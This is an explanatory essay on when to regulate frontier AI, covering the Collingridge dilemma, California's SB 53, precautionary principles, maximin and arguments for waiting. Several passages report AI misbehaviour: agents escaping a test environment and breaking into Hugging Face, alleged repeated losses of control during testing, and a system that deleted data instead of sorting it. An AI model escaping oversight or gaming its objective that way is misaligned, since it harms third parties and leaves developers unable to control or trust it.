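# Regulating AI Models Before or After a Catastrophe: Timing, Deployment Rules and Their Costs

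## The question of timing and the terms it uses

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments have argued since 2023 about whether to bind their developers by law, and much of the argument concerns timing. One camp wants binding rules in place before a model does serious harm, while the other wants lawmakers to wait until someone has shown such harm, because earlier rules may address the wrong problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, treats this as an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may lock in policies that do not work if it responds too early, or leave people exposed if it delays.

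Opinion on regulating AI models has moved quickly. In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models. By 2026 the US federal government was opposing state attempts to regulate them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws through June of that year by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of when to regulate a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology easily early in its life, but they cannot yet foresee which effects will need changing. By the time the effects are clear, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

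A rule written early can guard against the wrong danger. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that early authorities feared steam train passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the pressure vessels, which exploded. A law based on that fear would not have prevented the explosions. Waiting is also risky, because some releases can't be undone. Suppose a developer posts a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output, for anyone to download. If a dangerous ability is discovered a month later, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies.

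Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think people overstate the dilemma, since legislators can amend a bad rule. But they also concede that agreement on rules is hard to win and that institutions prefer stability to revision. An early mistake in a statute may therefore be about as hard to undo as one in a technology. Collingridge's own remedy was to keep both the law and the technology correctable by introducing the technology in small steps, with flexible designs and limited harm from each error. How well that remedy suits AI depends partly on what the law can regulate and when.

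### Rules before harm and rules after it

A before-harm rule imposes a duty whether or not any damage has occurred. For example, an owner who builds a house without a building permit has broken the law even if the house never harms anyone. An after-harm rule imposes a legal consequence only when damage occurs. A guest injured by a falling balcony, for instance, can sue the builder for negligence, but must show that the builder took less than reasonable care and that this caused the injury.

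A rule's age does not determine whether it is a before-harm or after-harm rule. Negligence law existed long before any particular balcony was built, but a negligence claim still requires an injury. The law also affects conduct beforehand, because a builder who expects lawsuits uses stronger bolts. New laws passed in response to a disaster are slightly harder to classify. They count as after-harm responses, but they usually impose before-harm duties on future builders, as when a city writes a fire code after a fire.

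A single bill can use both kinds. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a federal bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have government-assigned testers check models before release and make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries.

### Where a rule can apply in a model's life

Anthropic's model Mythos is a useful example. Anthropic gave it a restricted release in April 2026, after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes duties at several points in the life of such a model.

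The first stage is training, in which a developer runs thousands of chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's weights. Nobody can test the finished model's abilities at this stage, so a law that applies here needs another way to define which models it covers. Most legislators have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. California set its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model intending to use that much computation, so the law can apply to it before a finished model exists.

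The computation used to train a model is a rough measure of its danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and lets its AI Office add models below it. Outsiders also struggle to tell which developers have crossed these thresholds. CSIS notes that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). Mythos was not among them, probably because outsiders lacked the data rather than because it was small. SB 53 allows for some of these problems by directing California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider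 whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

Internal use follows training and often overlaps with it. Employees use the model before customers do, for instance to write code or help build its successor. Under SB 53, a "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A law that applied only from release would not cover this stage, including the possibility that a model evades its controls on the company's own computers.

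In a limited release, only selected customers get access, as with Anthropic's Mythos in April. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to any third party for use, so giving access to even a few customers counts as deployment, although in everyday speech the model is still unreleased. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count. A developer covered by the law must therefore publish a transparency report by the time the first customer gets access. Mythos also prompted the White House to briefly consider a government review before release, but in June it settled on a voluntary arrangement under which companies may give the government early access.

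Public release opens the model to everyone, either through a hosted service that the company can switch off or as weights to download. A regulator can still order changes to a hosted service after release, but release is the last point at which any rule aimed at the developer can keep a downloadable model out of circulation.

After deployment, a model stays in operation, perhaps for years, and people find uses for it that no tester tried. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Governments can also intervene directly. On June 12, 2026, about two months after the restricted release of Mythos, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

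"Before release" and "before harm" mean different things. A model can cause damage through internal use before it is released, and an order against a model already in service can still come before anyone is hurt.

### Two meanings of "catastrophe first"

People use the phrase "catastrophe first" for two separate claims. One is a prediction that lawmakers will act on AI only after a disaster. The other is a recommendation that they wait for a disaster, or at least for a demonstrated serious harm. A safety campaigner may believe the prediction and draft a bill now so that it is ready when a disaster happens. An economist may favor waiting but worry that nervous legislators won't. Someone else may hold both or neither. The term "catastrophe-first position" properly refers to the recommendation.

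Versions of the recommendation appeared throughout 2026. *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (Bolt, 2026) argued that practical effects, rather than predictions, should guide policy. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) took a milder position on the grounds that existing law already gives injured people some remedies. Beyer rejected the recommendation outright in September, saying "We cannot wait for disaster to strike", which Common Dreams (2026) used as its headline. This statement doesn't contradict the prediction, since Beyer may well expect Congress to wait and be trying to prevent it.

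The record of what legislatures have done can test the prediction, but even a long history of laws that followed disasters would not show that the delay was wise. Evaluating the recommendation requires comparing costs, including the costs of harms that earlier rules would have prevented.

The prediction that legislators will regulate AI only after a catastrophe is already false. California's legislators passed SB 53 in 2025, citing a "concern" that advanced systems could have dangerous capabilities rather than a catastrophe that had happened. Perhaps legislators will instead require disclosure in advance and leave the expensive duties until after a disaster. This narrower prediction holds up better. SB 1047 failed, and CSIS found that across the states the most burdensome proposals stalled, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

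### What the law counts as catastrophic

Any claim about waiting for a catastrophe needs some idea of what would qualify, and recent US statutes supply one. In SB 53 a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

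- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes some risks, such as those from information already public in much the same form. Other US bills use figures of 50 to 100 deaths, along with the same $1 billion.

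The words "single incident" narrow the definition considerably. If criminals used a model to run a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but none of the frauds would meet the definition. Slow or scattered harms, such as job losses or a gradual decline in public trust, also fall outside it. Because the definition covers a risk, a developer can face duties over a catastrophe that never happens. Waiting for a "catastrophe" in the statutory sense sets a considerably higher bar than waiting for evidence of serious harm.

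### Preemption and the federal testing center

In the United States, the question of when to regulate AI is tied to the question of who may do it. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. A draft bill released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, but it would give companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

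Preemption would leave developers with fewer before-harm rules if Congress displaced state duties and put little in their place, but with a stricter rule if Congress substituted a power to block releases. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the California, New York and Illinois laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Unlike preemption, this arrangement keeps the state laws in force.

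The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body that tests frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026, an executive order told agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center, still called CAISI here, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, but the testing is voluntary.

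ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report there informally. The center still seeks public input on its methods, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comment on a draft guide to evaluation on November 24. But anyone waiting for public evidence of harm before regulating would want test results for particular models, not only guidance on how to test.

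### Where the law stands in December 2026

Three states have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Newsom signed California's in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin law firm, 2025). New York's applies from January 1, 2027, according to the compliance site AI Law Tracker. Illinois's governor signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The EU is phasing in its AI Act and has delayed parts of it. Congress has not enacted a comprehensive AI law, and the federal bills Kornbluh surveyed on November 30 were still proposals. In September, President Trump asked companies to join a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

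## What the precautionary principle asks of a regulator

People who want rules before harm occurs need a reason to restrict something that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous. They usually appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of principles under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Much of its appeal comes from past delays, such as the asbestos case described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Decision-makers disregarded the danger until they had scientific proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

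### Rio, Wingspread and maximin

The mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. When there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against the damage. They can still decline to act because the threat is minor or the remedy costs too much.

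The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is more demanding than Rio. When an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Unlike Rio, it does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. The activity's proponent, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The statement also calls for an open, democratic process that includes those who might be affected, and for a study of all the alternatives, including no action. California's SB 53 is closer to Rio. Its legislators acted on a concern rather than on proof, but they did not require developers to prove a model safe before releasing it.

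A regulator using the maximin rule, short for "maximize the minimum", picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The regulator only needs to rank outcomes, not estimate their probabilities, so the rule appeals to people who think the chance of disaster is unknowable.

Few people would use maximin for every decision. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the first scenario has a 99% chance of occurring, that option is worth 6.99 on average and the other is worth 14.9.

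*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a less extreme rule, which gives the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. If the regulator gives the worst outcome a weight *w* and the best outcome the remaining 1 − *w*, the first option scores 7 − *w* and the second 15 − 10*w*. The first option scores higher only if *w* is above 8/9, which means caring about almost nothing but the worst case.

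Maximin sometimes recommends doing nothing, even though it can seem like the strongest version of precaution. The encyclopedia retells a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying for poorly understood reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. If the treatment fails, the total is −17, which is worse than the −12 from losing the lake untreated, so maximin recommends leaving the lake alone. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best one available in hindsight. It recommends the treatment, because treating the lake can turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 points worse than treating it.

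This supports the claim in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, that precautionary principles can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. Wingspread is clearly more demanding than Rio, but how demanding maximin is by comparison depends on the options, especially on whether the precaution might fail.

### The maximin argument for AI

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applied maximin to AI. Tokson was answering the computer scientists who write *AI Snake Oil*, who had argued that policymakers should not act on risks as uncertain as human extinction from AI. The argument has three premises:

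1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction.
2. Nobody can estimate the probability with any precision.
3. The cost of regulating is bearable.

Tokson concludes that governments should choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and takes that policy to be meaningful regulation now. The third premise is mostly implicit, but Tokson's support for California's SB 1047 reflects it. The article describes the bill as a small step that would impose basic safety requirements.

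Gardiner had already worked out when an argument of this kind is reasonable, using climate change as the main case. Gardiner (2004) took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: the people deciding must lack reliable information about probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner's fuller 2006 account adds that the outcomes must be realistic. The strength of the precautionary argument about AI therefore depends on how well its premises meet these conditions.

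The first premise is strong if the catastrophe is extinction, which hardly anyone would call acceptable. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, of whom just over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These opinions vary with who is asked and how, but they show that many specialists take the danger seriously. The premise is weaker for smaller disasters. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, and because the public values the benefits of activities such as driving, governments allow them even though they kill far more people every year.

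The second premise relies on a distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight both drew it in 1921, as the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein recounts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The distinction is hard to apply to AI, which falls somewhere between the two. Tokson's own article argues that the probability of extinction can't be quantified precisely, but that experts can estimate it by breaking it into steps: whether someone builds AI more capable than humans, whether that AI pursues goals that conflict with ours, and whether humanity then dies out. There are precedents for each step. For the second, Tokson mentions a system trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data instead, and for the third, the extinctions that humans and invasive animals have caused.

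The product of such estimates can vary widely. Giving the steps chances of 50%, 20% and 10% (each assuming the previous step has happened) yields 1%, while 80%, 50% and 50% yields 20%. But even a 1% chance of extinction would justify considerable expense under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without maximin. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) makes the general point that eliminating a very bad outcome can be worthwhile on expected value alone, even if the outcome is highly improbable. So Tokson's conclusion can hold without the second premise, but a regulator who relies on expected value also has to count the benefits lost because of a rule.

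That brings in the third premise, which I think is the weakest.

For climate change, Gardiner could cite a widely accepted estimate that stabilizing emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Gardiner quotes, calculated that this would delay a doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and what regulation would sacrifice depends on the rule. A required test that takes a few weeks sacrifices little, but a long ban might sacrifice new medicines, and a patient who needs one does not "care little" about the gain. Sunstein calls such possibilities "miracles", meaning very large benefits with a low or unknown probability, and treats them as a mirror image of worst cases. Tokson concedes that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocked probably outweighed the harms. The argument is therefore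 much stronger for duties that sacrifice little than for bans.

Tokson says regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, but maximin takes no account of reductions in probability. If a law cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, the worst case is still a catastrophe. To count that reduction as a benefit, a regulator has to use at least rough probabilities.

### Sunstein's objection and his narrower principle

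Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing". This version requires regulation whenever an activity might threaten health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids every possible risk forbids both allowing an activity and restricting it. For example, releasing a model that finds software flaws might help criminals break into hospital computers, while withholding it might leave hospitals with flaws they could have repaired.

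Defenders reply that few people hold the principle Sunstein attacks. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the objection depends on assuming that any risk triggers precaution and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions require a severe danger, and in many historical cases the harm from inaction was much larger than the harm from acting. This reply works well for Rio but less well for Wingspread, which sets no minimum level of harm. Wingspread does require regulators to examine every alternative, which would at least make them consider the risks of a rule.

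Sunstein also thinks weak versions add too little, because everyone already agrees that absolute proof isn't necessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees. He argues that a weak principle rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever evidence is uncertain, including cost-benefit analysis where nobody has usable probabilities. The history of asbestos also suggests that governments don't always follow even the weak version.

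Sunstein's alternative is a principle limited to catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst cases, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come much later. Regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than measurable risk. A companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), adds that regulators should pay to keep the ability to prevent irreversible harm later, an idea economists call option value.

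Limiting the principle to catastrophes avoids most of the paralysis, since the ordinary costs of a rule don't trigger it. The problem returns when both sides predict a catastrophe. If one official fears an uncontrollable model and another fears that a hostile government will build it first, they must take both risks seriously under the principle, but they can't use it to determine which is larger.

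### Which threats count

If a possible catastrophe is enough to justify a rule, people can justify almost any rule, or defeat any rule, by imagining a catastrophe. For example, someone could oppose a testing law by claiming that it will anger a god who then destroys the world, and nobody could prove otherwise.

The standard reply is that precaution applies only when a threat is plausible. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic sets this condition. The philosopher David Resnik, whose version the encyclopedia also describes, recommends "reasonable measures" against threats that are "plausible and serious". Showing that a threat is plausible requires scientific arguments, which Resnik would judge by criteria such as coherence, precedent, analogy and explanatory power. A plausible threat can still be very unlikely. Resnik's criteria for a reasonable measure include being effective,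 proportionate, cost-effective and consistently applied, but he does not require a measure to meet all of them.

The test easily rules out the angry god, but it is harder to apply to human extinction from AI, where one side sees precedents in misbehaving systems and the other sees science fiction. Druzin and colleagues quote a complaint by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that SB 1047 would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Under the Rio Declaration, a developer can't defeat a rule by saying that the danger is unproven, but it can still argue that the danger isn't credible. Much of the dispute is then about how much evidence a rule should need.

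### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin and colleagues, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law because many environmental treaties include it and it has spread to agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Under that principle, scientific disagreement about AI would not excuse inaction, because extinction is serious and irreversible.

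The next step in the argument is from permission to act to a duty to act. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence, even where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In its 2024 opinion on climate change, the tribunal said that states do not need scientific certainty before they act. The European Court of Human Rights also relied on precaution when it found that Romania had failed to assess some industrial risks seriously. Druzin and colleagues combine these rulings with the right to life, which they read as requiring governments to protect people from uncertain threats as well as known ones.

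The first step is the weakest because there is good authority against it. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that its reach in general international law was limited to the environment. The tribunal opinions came later, but they concerned the sea, and advisory opinions don't bind states as judgments do. The article makes a reasonable case for where the law could go, but it does not show that a government without an AI law is now in breach. Even if courts accepted the duty, a government would still have to choose among testing, licensing and other measures.

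### When the cost of delay multiplies

The case for precaution has so far depended on how bad the harm could be. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) adds an argument about how quickly harm could spread. A complex system has many interacting parts, and a small failure in one can spread to others. For instance, a power cut can take down the internet, which can then cause more power cuts. AI models are increasingly part of such systems, and a single model may underlie thousands of products, so one defect can appear in all of them at once.

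In such systems, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of acting early often just adds up. Kolt and colleagues compare this to a pandemic. If infections double every three days, a government that waits 30 days faces about 1,000 times as many infections, whereas acting 30 days earlier means 30 more days of restrictions. Late restrictions may not work at all, so the case for strong intervention can weaken even as the evidence improves. For AI, they suggest that regulators might have to tighten safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, rather than wait for a complete study.

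They acknowledge that the argument depends on how connected the system is. A model that runs in a closed environment probably poses less severe risks, so a regulator could more safely wait for better evidence. The losses from acting early can also compound, for example when a rule delays a model that would speed up research and the work that builds on it. The comparison with a pandemic is most convincing for harms that copy themselves or spread through shared infrastructure, and least convincing for a fault that stays within one product.

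### A worked example: a disputed biological threat

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to post a new model's weights for anyone to download. One team of biologists has tested the model and thinks it would help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Another team thinks it adds nothing to published textbooks. The regulator can allow the download, allow access only through the developer's servers with a filter on dangerous questions, or forbid release.

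Under the Rio Declaration, the regulator can't dismiss the threat just because the teams disagree. It has to ask whether a cost-effective measure exists, and the filter may well be one. If every available measure were very expensive, the regulator could allow the download.

Under the Wingspread Statement, the regulator should take precautions, and the developer has to make the case for safety. The statement doesn't specify how much proof is enough, which matters for AI because no test can show that a model will never help anyone make a weapon. It also calls for an open process, but publishing the test results could teach people what the regulator wants to keep from them.

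A regulator can't use the strong version of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein attacks, to decide whether to let people download a model. It forbids the download if the model could help someone build a weapon, but it also forbids blocking the model if doing so might slow work on a vaccine.

Applying maximin requires ranking the outcomes, and some invented numbers help show how the rule works. Suppose an open download brings benefits worth 10 points, filtered access brings benefits worth 8, and an attack does 1,000 points of harm. Experts' estimates of the chance of an attack with an open download range from 0.1% to 5%, and the filter cuts that chance to a tenth.

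| Policy | No attack | Attack | Average if the download carries a 0.1% chance | Average if it carries a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | 10 | −990 | 9 | −40 |
| Filtered access | 8 | −992 | 7.9 | 3 |
| No release | 0 | Not possible with this model | 0 | 0 |

A regulator following maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Here that means forbidding release, which has a worst case of 0, compared with −990 for an open download and −992 for filtered access. Filtered access ranks last because the filter lowers the payoff by 2 points and might fail. If a rival abroad is about to post an equally capable model, forbidding release no longer rules out an attack. Its worst case falls to −1,000, so the regulator would choose the open download.

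Under Gardiner's conditions, the regulator couldn't apply maximin so mechanically. It would ask whether the first team's account of how the model helps is realistic, then whether the 0.1% and 5% estimates are too unreliable to use, and finally whether the public cares little about the benefits it would lose. If the model is important for vaccine research, the last condition fails and maximin doesn't apply.

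A regulator following Sunstein's narrower principle would take special care to prevent the attack while still weighing the downsides of each precaution. Without the rival, filtered access has a higher average than an open download when the download's chance of causing an attack is above about 0.22%, and a higher average than forbidding release when that chance is below 8%. Filtered access is therefore the best choice across most of the disputed range. The open download is 1.1 points better at the bottom of the range and 43 points worse at the top.

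The complexity argument affects when the regulator should decide. Downloaded weights can be copied indefinitely, and some pathogens spread from person to person, so both the model and the harm could multiply while the regulator waits for the two teams to agree. It could require filtered access based on the first team's interim results and permit the download later if the second team turns out to be right, but it could not permit the download first and then return to filtered access.

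## The case for waiting until harm is shown

Someone who holds the catastrophe-first position would handle the disputed model differently. The developer could post the weights, and lawmakers would write binding rules only if serious harm followed. At its strongest, the case for waiting has five premises:

1. Rules written early address the wrong harms.
2. Rules are hard to repeal.
3. The benefits lost to a rule are large, and more certain than the risks.
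4. Harms will be small enough at first for people to correct.
5. Existing law already covers most harms.

If all five hold, waiting does little harm and regulating early does a lot, because courts can compensate the first victims while lawmakers learn what needs regulating. Even someone who thinks AI is dangerous could accept this argument if they expect the harm to start small.

The best-known defenders of waiting work at free-market think tanks, and some oppose regulation more strongly than others. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute accepts a federal AI law if it displaces state laws. In a second Cato article, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) favors light-touch rules on "core concerns".

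### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who advocates using technology to enhance human beings, proposed the proactionary principle as the opposite of the precautionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under the principle, anyone who proposes a restriction must assess the risks using the available science rather than popular fear, and must count both the restriction's direct costs and the opportunities lost to it. The restriction should also be proportionate to the size and probability of the harm.

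Unlike the Wingspread statement, More's principle places the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. So if neither team of biologists can convince the other, a regulator following More allows the download. The principle doesn't help the regulator decide which team is right. It allows precautions, but the regulator can't make them proportionate to the probability of harm without at least a rough estimate of that probability, which the biologists disagree about.

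### Early rules and the wrong harms

Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, illustrates the first premise with early motoring laws in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024). These laws required a man with a flag to walk in front of each car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a driver could control an engine better than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch for the flag instead of the car, so they were unprepared when the flag disappeared and cars sped up.

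Howell thinks modeling AI rules on drug safety would be a mistake. Drug regulators know roughly who might be hurt (the people who take the drug), and the manufacturer controls the product through its contracts. Developers of open models often don't control the software they build on or what other people build with their models.

But legislators have already anticipated one important kind of AI incident. The dangers listed in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, included cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was the kind of conduct the legislators had described, although it was not a catastrophe as the law defines one.

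SB 53 had been in force for six months and did not prevent the break-in, so a defender of waiting can argue that perhaps it only gave people a false sense of security. That is a fair criticism of the law's strength, since it mostly requires disclosure, but it doesn't show that the law addressed the wrong harm. Howell's premise is most convincing for detailed technical requirements and weaker for general duties to test and report, because these duties would help regulators discover which harms matter.

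### Rules that are hard to repeal

Adam Thierer, an analyst now at the R Street Institute, has long argued that technology rules outlive their usefulness. They last partly because some companies come to benefit from them. Howell expects compliance with AI rules to cost so much that only the largest developers can afford it. Once those developers have paid, they have a reason to defend rules that keep smaller rivals out.

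AI rules have not been especially durable so far. Druzin and colleagues recount that the Trump administration revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act. Defenders of waiting can reply that a president can revoke an order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress, and that a delayed rule is still law.

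Statutes are hard to repeal, but that is at least as good a reason to give them expiry dates as it is to wait. Thierer proposed in 2012 that every new technology rule expire within about two years. A law passed in the weeks after a disaster would also be hard to repeal, and legislators would have had less time to get it right.

### The benefits given up

In his 2010 essay *Accelerating AI*, Northwestern law professor John McGinnis opposed both banning advanced AI and regulating it heavily, partly because AI could help people manage the dangers of other technologies. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and Michael McLaughlin argued in 2019 that precaution would leave society with less AI and worse AI. Howell adds that nobody can predict the best uses of a new technology any better than the worst.

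These arguments are strongest against bans. In *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack a bill that they think would bring comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. The benefits of AI as a whole may be fairly certain, but only the benefits that a rule blocks or delays should count against it.

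Suppose a new model would bring the public $12 billion of benefits a year, and an accident involving it would cause $500 billion of damage. A test that delays the model by one month costs about $1 billion in lost benefits, so the test is worth requiring if it cuts the chance of the accident by more than 0.2 percentage points. A five-year ban costs $60 billion, so it would have to cut the chance by more than 12 percentage points.

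Defenders of waiting would say this understates the burden of the test. A month's delay can also hold up the models and products that build on the first one, and some small developers may never start. Howell thinks many innovations come from students experimenting in basements, who could not afford a compliance department. A compute threshold exempts most of these people, because they cannot pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. They would still lose out if the rules kept larger companies from releasing open models.

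### Small harms first

To support the fourth premise, Howell cites 123 cases of AI causing harm that Stanford University researchers recorded in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used AI. Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues more broadly that people learn to live with new technologies through trial and error. Huddleston's *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Cato, 2026) similarly argues that people have found ways to balance the risks without shutting down innovation.

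A low incident rate is weak evidence about how bad the worst incident could be. A town may go 50 years with only minor floods before its dam fails. The 2023 figures also cover models much weaker than those of 2026, so they are poor evidence about current ones.

The Hugging Face break-in partly supports the premise. It was alarming but limited, and OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards afterward. But people can correct a small harm only if they notice it and find the cause. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents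 more than 80 times during testing.

Small harms can warn lawmakers about large ones only if developers detect the small ones and report them. Anyone who relies on such warnings therefore has a good reason to support mandatory incident reporting, even though it is a rule imposed before harm is shown.

### What existing law covers

Howell and the interviewer, James Pethokoukis, point out that existing laws on consumer protection, product recalls, product liability and negligence already apply to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, reached a similar conclusion about English law in July 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, it found the law generally flexible enough to handle unintended harm from AI through familiar doctrines such as contract and negligence.

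American states are already using such laws. At least eight have sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to harm themselves or others, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

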